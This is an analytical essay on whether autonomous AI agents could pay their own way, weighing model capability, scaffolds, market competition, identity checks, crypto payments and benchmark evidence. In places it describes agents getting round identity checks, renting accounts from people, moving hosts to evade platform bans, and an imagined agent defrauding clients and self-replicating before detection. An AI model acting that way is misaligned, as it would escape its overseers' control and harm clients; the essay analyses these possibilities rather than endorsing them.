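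Aschenbrenner was also describing an employee, not a business. His remote worker joins a company that already has customers, colleagues and documents, and the company pays for its computing. He acknowledged that unhobbling might not go that far and leave us with only expert chatbots. AI companies have since added memory, longer reasoning and computer use, but they have also released much better base models, so we can't tell from progress since 2024 how far GPT-4 could have gone with a better system around it.

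### Whether the models are smart enough

The developer of the Automaton, who goes by Sigil, makes a bolder claim than either essay. In the project's description, Sigil writes, "We have built minds that can think for themselves", and complains that nobody has let them act for themselves by, for example, registering a domain or paying for the computer they run on. If Sigil is right, agents mainly lack access, and a wallet and a server would bring them much closer to supporting themselves.

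The LessWrong essay doesn't go that far, and says that agents can't yet survive alone. They get stuck in loops that use up tokens, struggle with websites, have difficulty testing their own software and need people to step in when they are stuck. Newer models may have fewer of these faults, but its author expected the fixes to come from smarter models and lower costs. The essay says that tools and strategies become more important than intelligence only once agents can cover their own costs. This is a reason to expect fast improvement after agents reach the capability threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold is low.

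Qu and colleagues write that some barriers to self-support are "not resolved by scaling alone", including staying reliable over long tasks, the lack of an objective check on results in open-ended settings, and the instability of systems that modify themselves. This supports the claim that better systems are necessary, but it doesn't imply that they would be enough with today's models. The third barrier counts against the view that today's models suffice, because that view relies on agents changing their own tools and strategies.

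The models may also lack something that a scaffold can't supply. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts from around GPT-5's release in 2025, suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, though its author admits to not knowing what is missing. A scaffold can store memories in files, but it is harder to see how it would supply the judgement to drop a bad client or turn down an impossible job.

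The claim that today's models are smart enough is empirical, but its supporters can always blame a failure on the scaffold. A fair test would vary the model and the scaffold separately in the same market. If an old model loses money with every scaffold that competent teams build for it, and a new model makes a profit with those same scaffolds, then the old model wasn't smart enough. If a new scaffold makes the old model profitable at the same prices, then the old model was smart enough.

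### A profit in one niche

Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that self-support is too difficult by pointing out that an agent can specialise in a narrow line of work or operate only when conditions are good. This is plausible because agents' failures cluster.

They cite a LinkedIn post by Benavides, who reports that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. At MiniMax M2.5's reported cost of $1 an hour, running the agent all week would have cost $168 and left $32. At $1.20 an hour, it would have lost money. Without the actual costs, we can't tell whether the blogging was profitable even for that week.

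Working only when there is demand is easier for software than for people, because software can shut down in between. Suppose Agent A succeeds 90% of the time and earns an average of $6 per attempt after model costs, but finds work only one month in four. If its server and subscriptions cost $60 every month, it needs 40 attempts in the busy month to cover all four months. If it can cut those costs to $5 in each idle month, it needs only 13. It would still need a host that keeps its files and restarts it when work returns.

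An agent that relies on a niche loses its income when the niche closes. Qu and colleagues themselves note that profit opportunities decay as platforms change their rules and defences, and that most existing agents with their own crypto wallets are fragile because they depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency. If Agent A's niche lasts for 100 attempts, the agent earns $600, enough to pay for 20 failed attempts at $30 each while it looks for another niche. Doing narrow work may require little general ability, but noticing that the work no longer pays and finding a replacement require much more. An engineer could choose the agent's first niche, but if the engineer has to choose every later one too, the agent still depends on human help.

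Complete accounts showing that one agent paid all its costs for several months would establish the niche argument. No single bankruptcy can refute it, but it would become hard to believe if well-funded trials across many kinds of work, with all costs counted, found no niche that lasted long enough to pay for the search for the next one.

### The comparison with human culture

The LessWrong essay supports its claim about tools by comparing agents to humans, who went from hunting mammoths to landing on the moon with essentially the same brains, because their tools, knowledge and coordination improved. Agents might likewise go from losing money to making it with the same model.

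The comparison does show that a fixed brain doesn't imply fixed abilities. Testing a model without tools therefore can't show that no system built on it could run a business. Agents also have an advantage over people, because an agent can copy its notes and code to another agent in seconds, while a child needs years to learn what its parents know.

But early humans could already feed themselves and raise children long before writing existed, so culture had time to accumulate. An agent that loses money on every job can operate only until its money runs out or its sponsor stops covering the losses. Human history is therefore a better guide to what might happen after agents can support themselves than to how capable they must be to do so.

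Humans also learn continually. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that training a deep learning model normally ends before deployment, after which the model never learns again. A carpenter who makes the same joint a hundred times gets better at it, but an agent that builds a hundred landing pages has only a longer file of notes, and its unchanged model must find the right note and apply it correctly each time. Reading the notes also costs money. If they add 10 cents to each of the 100 calls Agent A makes per page, its cost per attempt rises from $30 to $40, and it can't make a profit even if it never fails.

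The human brain was able to build up a complex culture from the start. Chimpanzees also use tools and learn from one another, but their tools have stayed simple. So a learner has to be capable enough before culture can greatly extend what it can do, and the analogy with human culture can't show that current models are capable enough.

The essay gives an example of such an improvement. Agent A notices that it keeps returning to the same bugs, so it tells its copy to log every attempted fix and to rethink its approach after seeing the same error three times. The copy then solves a bug with half the tokens. If that halved the cost of a whole job, from $30 to $15, the copy would break even at a success rate of 37.5% instead of 75%, using the same model with only a page of new instructions.

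That example is imaginary, and Qu and colleagues warn that when a real agent updates its memory, prompts or strategies, it can get worse at things it used to do well. Improvements also may not add up, and *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists how well they combine as a priority for further research. To test the premise, someone could give experienced agents and fresh copies of the same model the same stream of new jobs. If the experienced agents earned no more than the fresh copies after paying to write and read their notes, the premise would be wrong for that kind of work.

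### Copying and selection by profit

An agent can copy its improvements perfectly and still gain little from them. Suppose one of Agent A's copies cuts its costs to $15 per attempt and charges $25 per page. It breaks even at a 60% success rate, while a rival that still spends $30 per attempt loses money on every page. But if every agent gets the same instructions, they can all afford to charge less, and competition passes most of the saving to clients. Companies that run agents for their own profit can use the instructions too. Copies also share the same model and many of the same blind spots, so a change that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail.

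In the essay, profitable strategies spread. One agent bids low, wins more work and passes its strategy on to its copies, while another takes on jobs that are too hard and runs out of money. The author presents this as a matter of logic, but only part of it is. If copies inherit differences that affect profit, and profitable agents make more copies, then the profitable differences will become more common. Whether agents' profits reflect lasting differences or mostly luck is an empirical question.

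Luck can hide small improvements for a long time. Suppose two agents have Agent A's costs and prices and enough money to keep going, but one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 80%. After 20 attempts each, the better agent is ahead only about 57% of the time. Its chance of being ahead reaches 95% after roughly 400 attempts each. An agent with a 90% success rate would have the same chance of leading the 75% agent after only about 40 attempts each, so comparing profits can reveal large improvements fairly quickly.

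The rules for copying also matter. *Conservation is not an ecology*, a blog post about artificial-life experiments, describes populations of simple programs that had to earn the resources to survive and copy themselves. Surplus income didn't always lead to population growth, and when reserves were tight, a small disadvantage could be fatal. Agent A in the essay has a similar problem. It is instructed to make a copy when its balance exceeds $150 and to give the copy $50. At a 90% success rate, the parent keeps about $100 and is fairly safe, but nearly one in five copies would go broke through bad luck.

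An agent can also profit without being useful. One agent in the essay asks clients for 20% of the price up front, does no work and copies itself many times before the platforms notice. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader objection to Sigil's project. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he argued that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI produces slop instead of solutions to people's problems. An agent that sells to people gets some feedback, because unhappy clients can refuse to pay or decline to hire it again. But it learns little from a client who accepts a bad page without noticing.

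If an agent's past profits did not predict how well its copies do, selection by profit would not improve the agents. They could still reach the threshold if an engineer funded a hundred variants, measured their results directly and kept the best, without waiting for any of them to support itself. The engineer would also have good reason to keep the agents' profits.

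## The view that markets and identity checks set the limit

An engineer can also use the same model to sell landing pages directly and keep the profits, and the engineer has a bank account, past clients and a legal identity. An agent working for itself has to compete with people and companies like that. On the third view, better models alone won't make agents self-supporting, because a better model helps every seller who can pay for it and the agent still lacks its competitors' other advantages.

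### How competition removes the margin

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that pay for any work with measurable results will fall towards the cost of the computing needed to do one more job, even if the work once required years of training. In their model, checking stays expensive because it takes human time, so the profits go to sellers who can show that their work is sound and will pay if it isn't. The model is theoretical, but they point out that it fits how AI first spread widely in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

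Agent A's profit margin disappears as more sellers enter its market. Suppose each attempt at a page costs the agent $30 and 90% of attempts succeed, so each accepted page costs it an average of $33.33. It also pays $60 a month for a server and subscriptions. Clients buy a total of 200 pages a month. A lone seller can charge $40 a page, and the price falls by $2 each time the number of sellers doubles. All the sellers are agents with the same costs, and they share the work equally.

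| Sellers | Price per page | Pages each per month | Margin per page | Monthly profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 200 | $6.67 | $1,273 |
| 2 | $38 | 100 | $4.67 | $407 |
| 4 | $36 | 50 | $2.67 | $73 |
| 8 | $34 | 25 | $0.67 | −$43 |

With five sellers, each still makes about $21 a month, but with a sixth, they all lose money. A better model raises profits only until more sellers enter. If a new release raises everyone's success rate to 99%, an accepted page costs $30.30 and the market has room for ten sellers instead of five. With ten, each makes about $1 a month, and clients get most of the benefit.

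Companies may also have lower costs. If a company gets a bulk discount that cuts the cost of an attempt to $27, each accepted page costs it $30. It can charge $33 and make $3, while Agent A loses 33 cents a page at that price.

This argument has a gap, because competition pushes prices down towards costs, and an agent only has to cover its costs. It needs no wage and has no shareholders, so it could undercut a freelancer who uses the same model but also has to pay rent. But an agent that exactly breaks even will eventually run out of money through bad luck, as Agent A does at a 75% success rate. To last, it needs some margin, which it can keep only if it has an advantage that others can't quickly buy or copy.

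### What an agent lacks as a seller

Identity checks come up as soon as a business needs outside services. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who turns a sales dashboard into a software product. To register a domain name, Sam creates an account, enters card details and types in a code sent to his phone, then goes through similar steps for servers and payment processing. Some sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out. Models have since become much better at using websites, so forms and menus are a weaker obstacle, but a more capable agent still has no passport to show when a service asks for one.

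AI developers and outside evaluators run controlled tests of whether models can acquire accounts, money and computing power. These tests can show that a model can get past a barrier, but not that it could keep the account or earn anything with it.

Platforms can also remove an agent after letting it in. Qu and colleagues trace many of the risks that agents face to suspended accounts, access limits and policy changes. They also suggest that governments and platforms could make fully automated participation more expensive, or watch for software that buys computing in unusual patterns. An agent that sells through one marketplace would lose its reviews along with its account and have to start again as an unknown seller.

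Bank accounts, like other accounts, are hard for an AI agent to get because of identity checks. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that banks ask for identity documents and that card networks ask businesses for legal registration and a tax number. Software can create a cryptocurrency wallet without any of these, and whoever holds the wallet's key controls the money. But the wallet only helps with clients who will pay in cryptocurrency and suppliers who accept it. Card fees are also too high for very small sales. Xu puts a typical minimum fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, so a seller would lose money on a 10-cent sale.

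An agent can't sign a binding contract on its own, either. Xu points out that even an agent placed inside a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. When something goes wrong, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Florida that let a product liability case proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. They consider giving agents a limited legal status, so that clients could sue them and the law could require them to carry insurance, but warn that owners might use this status to escape liability.

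Clients will pay less if they have no one to sue. Suppose one landing page in 20 causes $100 of damage to the client's business. A company that compensates its clients can charge $40 and expects to pay out $5 a page. If clients knew that Agent A was equally careful, they would pay it $35 without compensation, and neither seller would have an advantage. But they don't know this, and if they fear that one page in five will cause damage, they will pay only $20. Agent A can't deposit $100 as a guarantee because it has only $50, and even if it could, someone would have to decide whether the page caused the damage.

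An agent that can do business with customers still has to find them. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino observe that companies learn about suppliers at work, at conferences and from colleagues, which are channels an agent lacks. It can send messages or place bids instead. But if Agent A, as an unknown seller, wins only one in 20 bids at $1 each, finding a job costs $20, about three times its margin on a $40 page. Some agents in real trials found no customers.

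### Why ratings don't yet solve the trust problem

Human sellers overcome a client's doubts by building up a record. ERC-8004, a set of public registries on several blockchains, should let agents do the same. An agent registers an identity, and clients leave ratings that anyone can read. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to mid-May. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

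The ratings were no more useful. Across three blockchains, Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as Sybils, accounts that appear to act together while posing as independent people. Without those reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left, compared with 16% on Ethereum. Anyone could fake or ruin a reputation for a median cost of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero.

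ERC-8004's designers never intended clients to rely on a raw average, and they expect others to build services that filter out bad reviewers. Until those services work, an earned good record looks much like a faked one. Xu suggests that agents with no assets could use their reputation as collateral for loans, but lenders have little reason to accept a reputation that can be faked for a few cents.

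A client can inspect the work instead, but that takes longer with an unknown seller. If it takes the client $8 worth of time to check a page from a stranger and $2 to check one from a regular supplier, the stranger has to charge $6 less. This discount would take up nearly all of Agent A's $6.67 margin.

### What x402 and AP2 solve

Machine-payment systems remove some of these barriers. One such system is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the web status code 402 ("payment required"), a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar. An intermediary submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the server then delivers the service. According to Webeconomia's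 *Pagamenti agentici* (2026), an Italian news report, buying such a service usually starts with opening an account, passing an identity check and buying credits, but an agent using x402 can skip these steps.

That makes it much easier for an agent to spend money. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. By September 2026, agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base alone, 87% of them for 10 cents or less. The largest category was model calls, which are also Agent A's largest cost.

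Selling is also simpler, since a seller can receive money at a wallet address without a bank account. So x402 gives a rough indication of whether payment barriers are what keep sellers from earning. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, matched Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services with payments on Base. The catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base but only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, 249 had earned at least $10 in total and 97 at least $100. At the reported cost of $1 an hour for running a cheap model, $10 would support an agent for ten hours.

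The total number of payments overstates demand. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days. About 85% of them went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a group of linked wallets. A facilitator pays the fees, so an operator can produce millions of payments at almost no cost. Only $188,000 demonstrably went to a service in the catalogue outside the payer's group. Independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, because some recipients aren't in the catalogue and some payments within a group may reflect real customers elsewhere.

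If the lack of a bank account were the main obstacle for sellers, more of those who no longer need one should be earning something. These results don't show that agents sell worse than people, since many of the sellers are probably ordinary developers and the market is new and small.

Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy", so a merchant who receives an order from software can't tell whether anyone authorised it or who is responsible for a mistake. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, describes AP2 as a way for agents, merchants and payment companies to coordinate around a user's authorisation. The user either approves a specific purchase or, in AP2's "Human Not Present" mode, approves limits within which the agent can buy. According to the FIDO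 Alliance, Google added support for this mode when it donated the protocol to the alliance.

Both modes require permission from a user, and an agent without a human sponsor has no such user. AP2 is therefore more useful for tools that spend their owners' money than for agents that support themselves. It could help an independent agent indirectly if people's shopping agents became its customers, or hurt it if merchants came to expect a user's signed permission with every automated order.

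Neither system can check whether a landing page is good. Xu proposes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a client's money and release it once the seller proves that the work is done. This works for calculations whose results a program can verify. But no program can prove that a page's design should satisfy the client, so the two sides still need someone to settle disputes.

### Whether the barriers stop agents or only slow them

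Qu and colleagues accept that platforms and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer, but don't think they can prevent them altogether. An agent that loses one host can rent from another in a different country, and no bank can freeze a wallet whose key only the agent holds. This is a good reason to think some agents could keep running, but a weaker reason to think they could earn enough, since the places that don't check identity may also have fewer clients.

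Often a barrier works like a cost. If Agent A can sell only to clients who pay in cryptocurrency, and they pay $35 a page instead of $40, the success rate it needs rises from 75% to 86%. A more capable model could reach that rate. But if no clients pay in cryptocurrency, no success rate is high enough. So capability can make up for some barriers but not others, and the third view is strongest where demand is missing.

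Clients may also check less than the trust argument assumes. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect competition to push companies to use unverified AI work, because each company gains from the speed while others bear part of the risk. An unknown agent could sell to such buyers, but they would be the least able to tell it from a worse seller, so it would earn little extra for good work.

Small niches may stay uncrowded for a while. Suppose a niche needs only 20 pages a month. Agent A, working there alone at $40 a page, makes $73 a month after paying for its server and subscriptions. The agent can survive on that, but few companies would enter the niche for $73, which is about what they would pay for half an hour of a skilled employee's time. Another agent, such as a copy of Agent A, might enter. If two agents split the 20 pages at $38 a page, both lose about $13 a month.

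### When a human lends an account

The simplest way around an identity check is for a willing person to open the account. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks, and an agent might similarly pay someone to be its legal representative. Some platforms may forbid this, and the person would take on liability for work they hadn't done.

Xu holds that agents remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries. That standard is too strict for economic autonomy, because an agent can depend on people and still support itself if it pays for their help. A company also needs people to sign for it, yet nobody would say that its directors are supporting it.

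Suppose an account holder wants $100 a month for the trouble and risk. With $60 in other monthly costs and an average gain of $6 per attempt, Agent A needs 27 attempts a month to cover all its costs. If it manages that, it is supporting itself, and the account holder is a supplier like the agent's server company. If the holder charges nothing, the agent receives a subsidy worth $100 a month.

The comparison with a company fails on ownership. A company legally owns its money, and a director who takes it commits a crime. Money that an agent keeps in someone else's account generally belongs to the account holder, who could keep it and shut the agent out.

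### Where the three views part

The three views disagree first about how much a scaffold can improve a given model. If a better scaffold could raise Agent A's success rate from 60% to 90% for a dollar or two per attempt, today's models might be good enough for some markets. If gains that large require a new model, self-supporting agents will have to wait for one. Someone who thinks markets set the limit could accept either result, because competitors can use the scaffold too.

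Learning from results could matter more to that third view than it first appears. An agent that keeps notes on what particular clients like has information that a rival can't get by buying the same model. But this helps only if the notes are worth more than they cost to read.

Ordinary task tests don't measure whether agents can win paid work and customers. A useful experiment would offer the same finished work twice, once under the name of an agent that clients know is independent and once under the name of an established seller. If only the established seller finds buyers, the problem is trust and identity. If neither does, the cause is more likely the product or the market. If both sell equally well but the agent still loses money, the problem is its costs or reliability.

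The views also differ in how much they assume that an agent earns its income in competition with others. The case for markets as the limit assumes that an agent has to sell something that clients could buy elsewhere. But donors who enjoy following an agent's life and speculators who buy its token aren't comparing it with cheaper suppliers, and an agent that steals doesn't need clients. If such income counts as self-support, an agent might cover its costs with far less ability than a competitive business would require.

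## How much a better scaffold adds to the same model

A new scaffold helps Agent A only if it raises the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost of an attempt. Benchmarks usually rank agents by success rate alone, so a scaffold can raise an agent's rank and still make the agent poorer.

### What each part of a scaffold does

Agent A can't earn anything without tools, because it can't read a client's brief or upload a page. Once it has the basic tools, further ones tend to add less, and each one raises the cost of every call because the scaffold sends the model a description of every tool each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this overhead for several coding scaffolds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step, while mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool runs commands, sends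 800. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard coding tasks changed by at most one task.

External memory, such as notes, files or a summary of earlier steps, lets the agent reuse what it has already worked out. This saves money if rereading the memory costs less than working out the same thing again.

A plan helps an agent divide up a job, but it can also commit the agent to a bad approach. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

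Checking a finished landing page doesn't by itself lower Agent A's cost per success. If the client would have rejected the page, the agent has paid for both the attempt and the check. The check is useful when each client gives the agent only one chance, because the agent can redo a bad page before the client sees it. Checking early can save more. Suppose an attempt costs $30 and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs $50. If a $1 check after the first $10 of work catches half of the failing attempts, and the agent abandons them, the average attempt costs $27 and each success costs $45.

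Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, which makes early checks more valuable. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised test of coding agents, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Runs in which the agent tested after its last edit had roughly double the odds of success, though agents may simply test more when the work is going well.

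Some scaffolds add supervising agents, which are extra model calls that advise or judge the agent doing the work. In METR's Triframe scaffold, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. If these extra calls tripled the number of tokens, Agent A's $30 attempt would cost $90, more than twice the price of a page.

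A single review at the end is cheaper. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. Averaged over the models, the scaffold with a reviewer did best, with 92.1% of cases correct, and the scaffold that made the model search for the bank's policy did worst, with 87.3%. But the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference for one of the four models.

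### Cutting a long job into checked parts

Checks can save far more on long jobs. In the earlier example, an agent with a five-hour horizon takes on a 40-hour job. If the risk of failure is constant, doing the whole job in one go takes 256 attempts on average and costs about $180,000, at $17.60 of computing per hour of human work.

If the job is instead split into eight five-hour parts, with a perfect check on each part before the next begins, a failure wastes five hours of work rather than up to 40. Each part succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, and the whole job takes 16 part-attempts at $88 each, or about $1,400. Without the checks, the agent would need a 40-hour horizon to finish the job as cheaply.

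This result doesn't depend on κ, because a five-hour part is exactly one horizon long, so by definition it succeeds half the time. With κ at 0.7, doing the job in one piece costs only about $13,700, but splitting it still saves about 90%.

Real checks miss some mistakes. The table assumes that a check passes every good part, that one bad part ruins the whole job, and that the agent starts again if the job fails a final test.

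| Bad parts caught | Part-attempts per finished job | Finished jobs with no bad part | Computing per good job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 100% | $1,400 |
| 99% | 15.8 | 92% | $1,500 |
| 90% | 14.5 | 47% | $2,700 |
| 45% | 10.3 | 3% | $30,300 |
| None | 8 | 0.4% | $180,000 |

Even when a check catches 90% of bad parts, more than half of the finished jobs still contain at least one bad part. The 45% row uses the detection rate assumed earlier for an AI checker that misses many of the same errors as the worker. With κ at 0.7, splitting the job and relying on this checker costs more than twice as much as repeatedly attempting the whole job. Splitting is worthwhile only if the checks catch at least 62% of bad parts.

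Checks also cost money. If a person at $150 an hour spends 20% of each part's length reviewing it, 16 reviews cost $2,400 and the job costs $3,800 in total, compared with $6,000 for a human worker. On these assumptions, a week-long job that could be divided this way was already profitable at the start of 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. Dividing the job into smaller parts saves money only up to a point. If every review takes half an hour whatever the part's length, and the risk of failure per hour is constant, the job costs about $4,000 in four parts, $2,500 in ten and $4,300 in 40.

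According to an appendix to the revised cost calculation, which dated self-support to late 2027, splitting a plan among agents is worse than letting one agent retry it. The example is a 160-hour plan, the length assumed earlier for starting a business, and agents with a 40-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7. One agent has an 83% chance of completing the plan within ten attempts. If ten agents each take a 16-hour part, each has a 69% chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. This is because the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task when κ is below 1, and every new agent starts afresh.

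The arithmetic is correct, but the single agent gets ten tries while each part gets only one. If someone checks each part and sends the failures back, the ten parts take an average of 14.4 attempts in total, or about 230 hours of work. Repeating the whole plan until it succeeds takes 6.2 attempts, or about 1,000 hours. The author reaches the same 230 hours for a market in which agents buy finished parts from one another, but doesn't apply it to agents sharing a plan.

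Someone must also divide the plan and fit the results together. If that takes 20 hours, it adds about 31 hours including retries, and splitting the plan still takes much less work overall. If it takes 140 hours, as the appendix considers, it adds about 740 hours including retries and brings the total to 970, which removes nearly all of the advantage of splitting. The appendix is therefore right about plans that are hard to coordinate or check, but wrong about plans that can be checked quickly and reliably.

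An agent starting a business can check some of its work itself, such as by sending itself a dollar to test a payment link, but it can't tell whether its website looks trustworthy until clients respond. If none do, it may not know which part of the business failed.

### Gains with the model held fixed

One large recent gain came from better memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing how many actions an AI and a human need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories (compaction). The test cost about $26,100 with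 the Standard harness and $18,800 with the Provider Adapter harness.

Those two scores use different reasoning settings, so they don't isolate the scaffold's effect. With both scaffolds at the "high" setting, the score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% and the cost fell by more than half. At the "low" setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the second scaffold used 49% fewer tokens.

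OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

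An engineer whose scaffold discards reasoning could therefore make a large and immediate saving. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and its own products use both settings, so an engineer who builds on those products already has the gain. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike a market, and their score isn't a success rate we can use in Agent A's accounts.

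In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found that changing the scaffold raised a model's complete solutions on coding tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. The control scaffold sent the model the full conversation, while the new one shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. If the cost per attempt stayed the same, this increase would cut the cost per success by 40%. Three other models also improved with the new scaffold. The gain matters most for an agent that saves money by using a small model with a small context window.

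The gaps are wider in other comparisons. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, but 34% with a generalist scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a test of general assistants, in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points.

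Some wide gaps in scores come from how well researchers connected a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Fixing a bad connection helps, but only once, and the gain is weak evidence of how much a working scaffold can still improve.

Davidson and colleagues estimated large gains in 2023 without running new experiments. Many of the models they considered had few tools and little reasoning ability of their own. Developers now train models to reason and use tools, so the model an agent buys access to already includes much of that gain.

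### Null results

METR has repeatedly tested whether commercial scaffolds beat its own. In the comparison published in February 2026, it ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing. It also ran GPT-5 in both Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Triframe. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

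A lack of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens. But METR's integrations with the two products were still rough, and both products are designed mainly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. An agent without a sponsor would also have no such user, so METR's conditions are fairly well suited to studying self-support in this respect.

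Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that many comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model reversed 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

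They did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than two on the larger set. An engineer therefore can't choose a scaffold based on its results with a different model.

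Dan and colleagues ran each of three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers a wider range of benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

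The evidence is mixed on whether better models need scaffolds less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73), but not on the share of tasks completed in full (+0.16). The second measure is probably closer to income, because clients pay for finished work.

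Most of these studies compare good scaffolds on tasks that a program can score. They show that replacing one good coding scaffold with another usually adds little. They don't test the checked-parts calculation, because an agent on a coding benchmark doesn't get a reliable check of each part before moving on to the next.

Costs vary more between scaffolds than success rates do. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. The difference in cost may be smaller, because the scaffolds count tokens differently and providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per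 solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

The scaffolds in Vats and Golev's study also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, while OpenHands, a scaffold with its own checking steps, sometimes submitted plausible but wrong work. OpenCode never submitted such work, but it ran out of time more often. Two agents with the same success rate could have very different reputations, because a client would probably forgive a refusal sooner than bad work.

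### Turning gains into months

If time horizons double every four months, a scaffold that doubles an agent's horizon saves four months of waiting for better models. The time saved is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gain in horizon, so a tenfold gain saves about 13 months. The same gain would save more time if models improved more slowly, about 23 months with a seven-month doubling time.

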